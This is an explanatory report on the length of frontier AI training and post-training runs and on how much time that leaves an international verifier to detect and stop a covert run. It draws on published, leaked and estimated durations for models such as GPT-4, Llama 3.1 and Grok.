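# How long frontier AI training runs last, and how much time that leaves to detect a secret one

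## Why does the length of a training run matter for detecting it?

An AI model learns from data during a training run, a very large computation on specialised chips. For frontier models, the most capable of their time, a run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would limit runs of this size. Any such agreement has to account for covert runs, in which a state or company trains a model it promised not to train and hides the work from the verifier, the state or body that checks compliance.

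The length of the run sets the verifier's deadline. Someone has to notice the run, confirm the suspicion, decide what to do and get the chips switched off before the training ends. A three-month run may leave time for inspections and diplomacy, but a three-week run leaves very little.

### What a training run consists of

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, an algorithm sets these weights, not a person. The model works through examples, and when it makes mistakes, the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The finished model is a set of files holding the weights, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run it.

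Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the longest single one. In it, the model learns to predict a very large body of data; a language model predicts the next fragment of text, trillions of times. Post-training is all later training of the pretrained model. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to success. During both stages, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so that they can resume the run after a breakdown instead of starting over.

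Pretraining used to account for most of the gain in capability from one model to the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. A rule that covered only pretraining would therefore miss much of this improvement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts any process that optimises a model's weights as a training run and sets a separate, lower limit for post-training.

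The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A run of 10^25 FLOP is large enough to bring a model under the strictest tier of the European Union's AI Act. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip often used as a reference for comparison, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At a realistic 40% of that speed, a single H100 would need nearly 800 years to perform 10^25 operations.

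So developers divide the work among thousands of chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second, in which the chips compute and then exchange results, and every step waits for the slowest chip. The steps have to run in order because each one starts from the weights that the previous one produced. This explains why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, defines large-scale development as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months.

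### Calculating the duration

Four quantities fix how long a run takes:

**duration = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time moving data through memory and waiting for earlier calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, uses the same relation in reverse to estimate a run's total FLOP from its hardware and duration. It gives typical utilisation for language models as 20% to 60%, and the usual length of state-of-the-art runs as two to four months.

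Take a run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents, an H100-equivalent being the computing power of one H100 whatever the make of chip. At 40% utilisation:

- speed achieved = 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- duration = 10^25 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The same run takes about 290,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip running for one day). A developer could finish it in 116 days with 2,500 chips, or in about a week with 40,000 if utilisation doesn't fall as the cluster grows.

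An outsider will seldom know all the terms. The example run takes 58 days at 20% utilisation and 19 days at 60%, so a verifier who knows the chip count and the intended size of the run could still be wrong about its length by a factor of three. The number format adds more uncertainty. Erben and colleagues note that 8-bit arithmetic typically doubles a chip's peak speed, which would halve the duration if utilisation stayed the same. The result is also a computing time, and the wall-clock duration (calendar time from start to finish) is longer if the chips stand idle after failures and the utilisation figure does not already average over those gaps.

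Drafters can use the formula to choose their limits. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A cluster of that size, running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, takes 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, the point at which their draft prohibits training altogether. A violator could still reach 10^24 FLOP, but taking two years to do so would make the attempt unattractive.

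### What an agreement might forbid, and from when

Rules on training mostly target chips and FLOP because these are easier to observe than data and algorithms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas large-scale computing needs physical equipment that others can detect and measure.

An agreement could ban training runs above a certain number of FLOP, or it could require a licence before a run above a certain size starts. The draft by Scher and colleagues does both. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a less strict arrangement, in which developers notify their government or an international body before a run, and computing providers check the notification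 before granting access to their chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which provide for approval by some authority before training.

A pause goes further, temporarily stopping all frontier development by the parties. Scher and colleagues want theirs to last, potentially for decades, until researchers can make much more capable systems safe. Baker and colleagues give a narrower example of a possible rule, which would halt development of a particular model while it would pose unmanageable security risks. Existing law is milder than any of these proposals. The AI Act has a reporting requirement that doesn't prevent anyone from training. A provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose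 AI Models* (2025).

The choice of rule affects how early a run becomes a violation. At a steady pace, the 29-day run in the example passes 10^22 FLOP after 42 minutes and 10^24 after about three days. If runs need a licence from 10^22 FLOP, this one is illegal almost from the start without one. If the only rule is a cap of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the run is legal for its first two weeks, and a verifier who found it in the second week would have grounds for suspicion, but the run would not yet have broken the rule.

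### Why the end of the run is the deadline

Switching off the chips before a forbidden training run ends prevents the model from being finished. Afterwards, the model is a set of files, and using it takes far less hardware than the thousands of linked chips needed to train it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring large training runs, warns that people can copy the weights from a violating run undetectably and then use the model on consumer hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them.

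Scher and colleagues also argue that if a system exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments have to control the use of chips as well as training on them, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. They say the same of a system that could automate much of AI research, because it could help its owners find training methods that get around limits on hardware.

The end of a training run is only an approximate deadline for detecting it. A government that raids a data centre the day after training ends may still seize the only copy of the model, and a freshly pretrained model may need weeks of further work before it is much use. But the verifier could hardly be sure that nobody had already copied the model elsewhere. Stopping a run shortly before it ends may also be too late. Shavit observes that a model's prediction error falls only slowly as training computation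 grows, and concludes that missing a run that uses less than twice the permitted computation may matter little. By the same reasoning, a run that inspectors halt at 90% leaves behind a checkpoint not much worse than the finished model. A verifier would therefore want to stop a run well before it finishes, and to secure its checkpoints as well as its chips.

### The timing condition

Two intervals have to fit inside the run. The detection delay, D, is the time from the start of the covert run to the first finding that it is under way. The response time, R, is the time from that finding to the moment the run stops. If T is the run's wall-clock duration, the verifier succeeds only if

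**D + R < T**

The detection window is what remains of the run after setting aside the response time: W = T − R. A finding later than this comes too late to stop the run. Suppose that a covert run takes 90 days and that the verifier and its allies need 30 days to respond:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The covert run starts |
| 60 | The detection window closes |
| 90 | The run ends |

Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and stopping it takes 30 days once it is found. If the verifier finds the run on day 20, the chips stop on day 50. If the verifier finds it on day 75, the response would take until day 105, 15 days after the developer finished the model.

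Shortening the run shrinks the detection window by a larger proportion, because the response time stays the same. If the violator doubled the number of chips and finished in half the time, 45 days, the window would fall from 60 days to 15. The 29-day run calculated earlier would leave no window, because even if a verifier noticed it in the first hour, the response would come a day after the run had finished.

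Some of the response time goes to logistics. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of an airport with international flights. Decisions are likely to take longer. Under their draft, inspections at suspect sites need approval from an Executive Council that acts by consensus and has the United States and China as its first members. A first finding may also be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues list what a verifier could then do, in rising order of severity: ask for clarification, open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, demand a temporary pause of the cluster, or impose partial penalties. Each exchange takes days while the training continues, except the temporary pause, which halts the run before anyone has settled whether it broke the rules. An agreement that allowed such a pause early, on suspicion alone, could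 cut the response time considerably, but it would sometimes interrupt lawful work.

Secrecy affects only one of the two intervals, the detection delay. Scher and colleagues use "breakout" to mean an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. If a state attempted a breakout openly, others would detect it almost immediately, but they would still have to respond before the run ended.

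### Stopping a run and proving that it took place

"Detecting" a covert run can mean finding it in time to stop it or establishing, possibly months later, that it happened. The timing condition applies only to the first. The second has no deadline tied to the run's length, but it depends on whether the evidence survives.

Shavit's design is mainly of the second kind. Each chip saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory at random moments, and the owner keeps a record of every large run, with its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and test whether each snapshot could have come from a run the owner declared. In his worked example, the aim is to catch a violation within 30 days after it ends. For the 90-day run, the system could meet that target by catching the violation on day 120, two months after the detection window closed, when the violator would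 already have the model.

Proof of a secret training run can still be useful if it comes late. Shavit assumes an opponent that will cheat only if it can keep appearing compliant, and knowing that it will almost certainly be exposed later may be enough to deter it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists deterrence and building confidence among the purposes of verification, alongside detecting breaches. Later exposure is less likely to deter a government that wants the model badly enough to accept sanctions.

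Evidence that arrives early enough to stop a run also tends to be less conclusive. Koopmanschap and Barten separate measures that catch prohibited work as it runs from audits that expose false declarations afterwards. The power meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose is a measure of the first kind. It detects the regular rhythm of training while the chips are working, but other kinds of computing with a similar cycle also set it off. A matched snapshot of the weights is far more specific evidence, but it comes later. A verifier who relies on the quick signal may have to use part of the response time to find out what caused it.

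Inspectors can adapt the slower method to the earlier deadline, but this takes more inspections. Shavit suggests setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the forbidden size and sampling chips continuously. For an owner of 100,000 chips, he calculates that a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP takes 771 chip inspections a year. Setting the threshold at roughly a quarter of that size raises the number to 2,980, and inspectors might still not detect the run until 30 days after it had passed the quarter mark.

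## How long have frontier pretraining runs lasted?

The 90-day run in the examples above is realistic, since pretraining one of the largest AI models has typically taken about three months. That figure is based mostly on outside estimates, because the companies with the most capable models seldom publish their training times. Where developers have published enough to work out a duration, it ranges from about seven weeks to nearly four months.

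Some developers publish a run's duration or its start and end dates. Others publish only the chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), which can be divided by the number of chips to estimate the duration. This estimate is usually a minimum, because chip-hours tend to leave out time when chips stood idle, and the developer may not have had all the chips from the first day. Developers of closed models publish neither figure, so outsiders work from leaks, satellite images and executives' remarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, lists training times for more than a hundred models since 2010, and several figures below come from its list.

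| Model (developer) | Published | Chips | Chip-hours | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 10,000 V100 | 3.6 million* | 15 | outside estimate |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4; 3,072 for part of the run | 8.4 million* | 64 | disclosed |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | 384 A100 | 1.1 million* | 117 | disclosed |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 25,000 A100 | 54–60 million* | 90–100 | outside estimate from leaked data |
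| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | up to 16,384 H100 | 30.8 million | at least 78 | computed from chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 2.7 million | 54 | computed from chip-hours |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | at least 100,000 H100 available | undisclosed | 90 | outside estimate |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 40,000–100,000 H100 | 86–396 million* | 90–165 | outside estimate |
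| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | July 2025 | – | – | 133 | Epoch AI's list |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss AI Initiative) | September 2025 | 4,096 GH200 | 6 million | 61, or about 90 with overheads | computed from chip-hours; developers' estimate |
| Olmo 3 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | December 2025 | 512, then 1,024 H100 | 1.0 million* | 47 | disclosed |
| Grok, 2 trillion parameters (xAI) | run due to end July 2026 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 36–63 | inferred from Musk's remarks |

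Chip-hours marked with an asterisk are the number of chips multiplied by the duration. The V100, A100 and H100 are successive generations of Nvidia chip. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and the GH200 combines a chip of the H100's generation with a conventional processor. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

### Runs before 2025

OpenAI did not say how long it trained GPT-3, but in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson and colleagues (2021) calculated a training time of 14.8 days on 10,000 V100s. Google's PaLM paper reports 1,200 hours on 6,144 chips and 336 hours on 3,072, for a total of 64 days, including some downtime and repeated steps.

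A training run can last much longer than another of similar size if it uses fewer chips. BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained BLOOM from 11 March to 6 July 2022. By Epoch AI's figures, BLOOM took only about a fifth more operations than GPT-3, but the run lasted nearly eight times as long because BigScience had 384 chips and OpenAI had thousands.

The usual figure for GPT-4's training time comes from a leak. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the slowdown in pretraining, leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI lists 95 days, the midpoint of that range, so its figure probably isn't independent. These numbers are consistent with Epoch AI's compute estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which 25,000 A100s would complete in 95 days at 33% utilisation,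 well within the typical range.

Meta published far more about Llama 3.1 405B, but estimates of the run's length still differ by about three weeks. The model card gives 30.84 million H100-hours, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that Meta trained on up to 16,384 chips. If all of them worked throughout, the run lasted 1,882 hours, or 78 days. The formula from the previous section gives 67 days, for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and Epoch AI lists 89. Any stretch with fewer chips, or uncounted idle time, would make the run longer than 78 days and closer to 89.

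Dividing chip-hours by the number of chips is probably more accurate for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining on a cluster of 2,048 chips, or 54 days. It also says that pretraining took less than two months and that the team never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. Unless the stated chip-hours leave out a lot, the run lasted between 54 and about 60 days.

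### What breakdowns add

Meta's paper on Llama 3 also contains the best-known record of hardware failures during a large run. The record covers only 54 days of the run, and the match with DeepSeek-V3's total is a coincidence. Training stopped 466 times in that period. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for maintenance and similar reasons. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

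A single faulty chip can halt the whole job, and the developer then has to replace or bypass it, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. Even so, Meta kept the cluster doing useful training more than 90% of the time, so the stops took up less than six of the 54 days. Nearly all the recoveries were automatic, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times.

Larger clusters fail more often. Meta's record averages about one unexpected stop per 50,000 chip-hours. If the rate per chip stayed the same, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. A developer who needed half an hour to restart would make hardly any progress, so runs on that scale depend on very fast recovery, hardware that fails less often, or software that keeps running without the broken part.

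Less experienced teams can lose much more time than Meta did. The Swiss AI Initiative trained Apertus 70B on a public supercomputer, and *Apertus* (2025), its technical report, puts the main run at around 6 million GPU-hours. That is 61 days on 4,096 GPUs, but the total excludes failures, downtime, the loading of weights and the slow performance of the early weeks. The developers estimate that someone with a working setup could realistically train the model on the same number of GPUs in about 90 days with overheads included, which is nearly 50% longer. That estimate assumes the early problems are already solved, so the original run may well have taken more than 90 days.

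### Open models in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent figures come from developers who publish nearly everything about their models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, gives wall-clock time directly. The institute pretrained its 32-billion-parameter model in about 47 days. The main phase took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024. The last two or three days were spent on shorter stages that often end pretraining, one on selected data and one on long documents. About 56 days passed from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished model, including post-training.

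Olmo 3 also provides a check on durations estimated by dividing chip-hours by cluster size. Its main phase used about 977,000 chip-hours and took 44.5 days. Someone who knew only the chip-hours and the final cluster size of 1,024 chips would estimate 40 days. The error is small because the cluster grew early. If the cluster had doubled in size halfway through the 44.5 days, the same method would have given 33 days.

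Estimates of a run's length can also be too high. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the Swiss model's successor, lists about 2 million GPU-hours of training, including 1.5 million for the main stages of the 70-billion-parameter model. The developers had an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours for the whole project, which also covered experiments, evaluation, post-training and a smaller model. On 4,096 chips, 1.5 million GPU-hours would last 15 days and 9 million would last 92, so an outsider who saw only the allocation could overestimate the run's length sixfold. The run was also short because the developers started from the earlier model's weights instead of from scratch.

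None of these projects had a frontier-sized cluster. *Apertus* reports 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for the first 70-billion-parameter model, about a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, and Olmo 3 used even less. Their durations are reliable, but a run of this size can last almost any length of time, depending on how many chips the developer can get. For example, Epoch AI also lists LG's EXAONE 4.0, which took 133 days for 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a production run that ByteDance described in 2024, which took 21 days for 3.9 × 10^24. At 40% utilisation, LG's run would have needed about 590 H100-equivalents and ByteDance's about 5,400.

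### What xAI has announced

Elon Musk often comments publicly on the training runs of xAI, his AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. His remarks are the closest thing to a dated record of frontier runs in 2026, but remarks like these establish little about how long a run lasted.

Grok 3, from February 2025, is the largest model with a duration on Epoch AI's list, at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and 90 days. xAI built the Colossus data centre in Memphis to train it, and Musk posted on 2 September 2024 that the first 100,000 H100s had come online that weekend (Fortune, 2024). Epoch AI dates the model to 17 February 2025, which left 24 weeks for both pretraining and post-training. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the run would take 101 days, but Musk expected to double the cluster within a few months, which would have shortened it. Ninety days is therefore plausible, though it depends on a FLOP estimate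 that xAI has not confirmed.

Of the 2026 runs, the one with the best-known dates is that of a Grok model with 2 trillion parameters. According to the news aggregator Digg, Musk said on 28 June that its training had begun a few weeks earlier and would end in late July. According to *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), he said on 18 July that initial training would finish the following week, which is consistent with his earlier forecast. If "a few weeks" means two to five, the run started between 24 May and 14 June and lasted between 36 and 63 days. The start date is a vague recollection, the end date is a forecast, and both are second-hand, so this estimate could easily be off by a couple of weeks.

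Musk has given end dates but no start dates for two other runs. The 1.5-trillion-parameter model before this one had finished pretraining by May 2026, according to IT之家, but Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) dates the announcement to 5 June. Even a week or two's discrepancy matters for a two-month run. In September, Musk said the 2.5-trillion-parameter Grok 4.8 would finish training that week and move on to reinforcement learning, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026).

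xAI finished a larger model about every two months from late spring to September, but each run could have lasted much longer than two months because xAI trains several models at once. On 8 April Musk said that Colossus 2, the company's second and larger data centre, was training seven models simultaneously, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article in a Chinese AI publication.

Knowing how many chips each run used would help, but xAI has not said. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of the site drawn from satellite images and company documents, estimates its capacity at 556,000 H100-equivalents in early April and 1.1 million by mid-June. It lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users alongside xAI. The 2-trillion-parameter run started at about the time the site doubled in size, so even if xAI published the number of chips used on the first day, the number on the last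 day might be quite different.

Announcement dates can be a misleading guide to how long a training run lasted, as Grok 5 shows. Two of the seven models in training on 8 April had 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, and Musk did not say which would become Grok 5. According to 新智元, xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, and it was still not out on 7 December. Counting from 8 April to release would already give eight months. In that time, Musk announced that 25 years of SpaceX's data would go into the model, and he said that a team had spent six to eight months rewriting the company's training software from scratch. Either change could have led xAI to stop the run and begin again, or to postpone most of it. The eight months may cover one long run, several abandoned ones, or a short run with long waits before and after it.

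### Estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic

Epoch AI estimates that the pretraining run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, probably lasted 90 to 165 days, with a 10% chance that it was shorter and a 10% chance that it was longer. It puts the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September.

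Most of the spread comes from not knowing the exact dates within those months. A run from May 31 to September 1 lasts 93 days, and one from May 1 to September 30 lasts 152. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster and the dates than about the model's FLOP, so it did not derive the duration from the FLOP. It was estimating what OpenAI had spent, and the duration was an assumption in that calculation. The range reflects the uncertainty, but its ends are two and a half months apart, which limits its use to a verifier.

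Nobody can yet do as much for Anthropic's models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure includes post-training, which leaves less for pretraining. A reply there points out that the company's largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

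The disclosure leaves out the number of chips. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days and 32,000 take about 90, so Anthropic could have trained these models in about one month or about three. The disclosure still makes short frontier runs more believable, because a cluster the size of the original Colossus could now pretrain many leading models in under a month.

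OpenAI's runs may also have become shorter for a while. GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates that Transformer cites. If OpenAI used at least as many chips for GPT-5, the run was shorter. But large companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and outsiders don't know what share a given run gets.

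The leading laboratories keep these numbers private for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that even the FLOP disclosure would have some downside for Anthropic, IT之家 reports. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve of their models' pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, remarked in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "labs rarely share this kind of data". Kaplan wants companies to agree on measures for slowing down at dangerous points. Loss could be one such measure, but it doesn't reveal how long a run took.

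### The range and the typical length

Epoch AI's list contains six language models above 10^25 FLOP, and their durations are remarkably close together:

| Model | FLOP | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 |

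On the same list, training runs for language models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP lasted from 21 to 180 days. The closer agreement among the larger models may be real, because a company that has spent heavily on a cluster wants a finished model in time to compete and may be willing to wait only about three months. It may also result partly from how people estimate durations. The figures for Grok 3 and Gemini are round numbers, GPT-4's comes from a leak, and analysts who don't know the length of a run tend to assume a few months. For example, Josh You of Epoch AI, explaining to Transformer why OpenAI had not attempted a much larger model, estimated that one run would tie up half the company's chips for three months. The six durations are therefore weaker evidence than six measurements would be. Only Llama 3.1's can be checked against published chip-hours, and it could be as short as 78 days.

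All six models date from before March 2025. Epoch AI found that frontier training times had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and its estimate for GPT-4.5 allows for a run of more than five months. The few clues from 2026 suggest shorter runs, with xAI's 2-trillion-parameter model at five to nine weeks and most Claude models under 10^26 FLOP.

The evidence suggests that pretraining a frontier model takes from about five weeks to five and a half months. About three months was typical up to early 2025. There is too little evidence to name a typical length for 2026, and a verifier who assumed 90 days could overestimate a run's length by a month or more.

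## How much time do the stages before and after pretraining add?

Before pretraining, developers test their plans on small models. Afterward, they usually spend days or weeks on further training before the model is ready to use. Both stages could add to the time a verifier has to detect a secret run. But a developer can end pretraining early and still have a usable model, or skip most of it by starting from an existing model.

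### From first experiments to a finished model

A large run is too expensive to repeat, so developers settle the main choices on small models first. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the preparations for the largest, which has 375 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To choose the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between updates to its parameters, the team trained small models in three widths. It tried nine learning rates for each setting; the learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. The team then halved the batch size it had planned for the large run.

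Other developers also start with smaller models. The Olmo 3 team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek prepared its reasoning model R1 with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, then moved to a 660-billion-parameter model, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

Each experiment can be small. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which fits many experiments into a single training run, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on eight H100s in 15 days. But companies run so many experiments that final training runs account for only a minority of their spending on research computing, according to Epoch AI.

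Pretraining needs the most chips. Many developers now follow it with mid-training, in which the model still learns to predict text, but from longer and more carefully chosen documents. Post-training comes next, starting with fine-tuning and usually ending with reinforcement learning. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives an unusually complete breakdown for a small model. Pretraining took 23 days on up to 512 A100s, and training on long documents took another 20 hours. Mid-training took seven days on 64 chips. Post-training used 4,000 chip-hours, which would take 64 chips about two and a half days.

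Developers test the model throughout, and testing can delay the next stage. After fine-tuning, for example, the Olmo team spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging candidate models before moving to the next stage. Companies also test a model with users before releasing it. A covert developer could skip much of this testing, since it has no public release to prepare for.

### How long post-training has taken

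DeepSeek reported that it first trained R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, in about 198 hours on 512 H800s. R1 itself took roughly 80 hours on the same number of chips, and creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours. Together, these steps used about 147,000 chip-hours, less than 6% of the 2.66 million used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, the model from which both R1-Zero and R1 started.

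MiniMax, another Chinese company, completed the reinforcement learning for its M1 model in three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700, according to *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Those figures exclude an earlier, larger stage, in which MiniMax trained the model it started from on another 7.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The model uses 45.9 billion of its parameters for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the extra pretraining took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is some 60,000 chip-days at 40% utilisation, compared with fewer than 11,000 for the reinforcement learning.

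*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer period of two months on 512 H200s (H100s with more memory). The team started from another company's pretrained model, GLM-4.5-Air. The two months cover fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and several trial runs.

Trial runs also took up much of the time for Olmo 3. According to *Olmo 3*, post-training lasted about nine days, partly because the team had little theory to predict the right settings and had to run each stage several times. It fine-tuned four candidates side by side, on 256 chips each, for 36 hours. A full set of trials for the next stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took another five days, at least one of which was lost to breakdowns. The team later continued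 its best run for 21 more days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

The 2026 reports give similar durations. Post-training of the 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model took 13.3 days, 8.6 for fine-tuning and 4.7 for reinforcement learning. These figures exclude the gaps between stages, when the team prepared data, ran trials or waited for chips. The reinforcement learning was short partly because the team trained five specialist models in parallel, each for a different kind of task, and then merged their weights in a few minutes. Post-training of the 7-billion-parameter version took slightly longer, at 14.1 days. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters improved an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, with a final training run of three weeks. The team never had more than 368 B200s, chips from the generation after the H100.

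All of these models used much less training computation than the largest models. For a frontier model, the best evidence is the gap between the end of Grok 4.5's pretraining and its release. Musk confirmed in late May 2026 that the underlying 1.5-trillion-parameter model had completed training, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, released the finished model on 8 July with the post *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026). If "late May" means the 21st to the 31st, the gap was 38 to 48 days. Tech Times dates the announcement to 5 June, which would make the gap 33 days.

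Most of that gap was probably training, though some of it may have been waiting, since earlier updates had pointed to a release in mid-June. When Grok 4.5 entered private testing at SpaceX and Tesla on 28 June, three to five weeks after pretraining had ended, Musk said that reinforcement learning was still improving it.

| Model | Published | Chips | Days | What the days cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
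| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 512 H800 | 8 | reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 512 H800 | 3 | main training, without data creation |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 512 H800 | 21 | reinforcement learning |
| INTELLECT-3 | December 2025 | 512 H200 | about 60 | all post-training and trial runs |
| Olmo 3 32B | December 2025 | cluster of 1,024 H100 | 9 | all post-training, with trials and evaluation |
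| Olmo 3.1 32B | December 2025 | 224 H100 | 21 more | further reinforcement learning |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | tens of thousands of GB300 | 33–48 | end of pretraining to release |
| Thomson 1.0 Large | August 2026 | up to 368 B200 | 21 | final training run |
| K2-Horizon 375B | November 2026 | H200, number undisclosed | 13 | fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without gaps |

### Reinforcement learning as a computing load

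Reinforcement learning puts a different load on the chips from pretraining. It repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. The model receives a batch of tasks and makes several attempts at each.
2. A program or another model scores the attempts, for example by running tests on code the model has written.
3. The training chips adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely.
4. The new weights go to the chips that generate attempts, and the cycle starts again.

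The K2-Horizon team scores each attempt against the others at the same task:

**advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group**

Suppose the model attempts a maths problem 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, comparing them provides no training signal, so the team discards the group.

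Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts. For each update, Senghaas and colleagues had their model attempt 256 tasks 16 times each, for a total of 4,096 attempts of up to 65,536 tokens each. A cycle took about 25 minutes. Of the 480 chips they used for reinforcement learning, 352 generated attempts and 128 trained the model.

A model generates an attempt with the same computation it uses to answer a user, producing one token after another from its current weights. The chips that generated attempts for INTELLECT-3 worked independently of one another and ran standard software for serving models to customers, with extra commands for loading new weights. Kimpson and colleagues' power meter relies on the regular rhythm of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, only the training chips have this rhythm, and they made up about a quarter of INTELLECT-3's chips.

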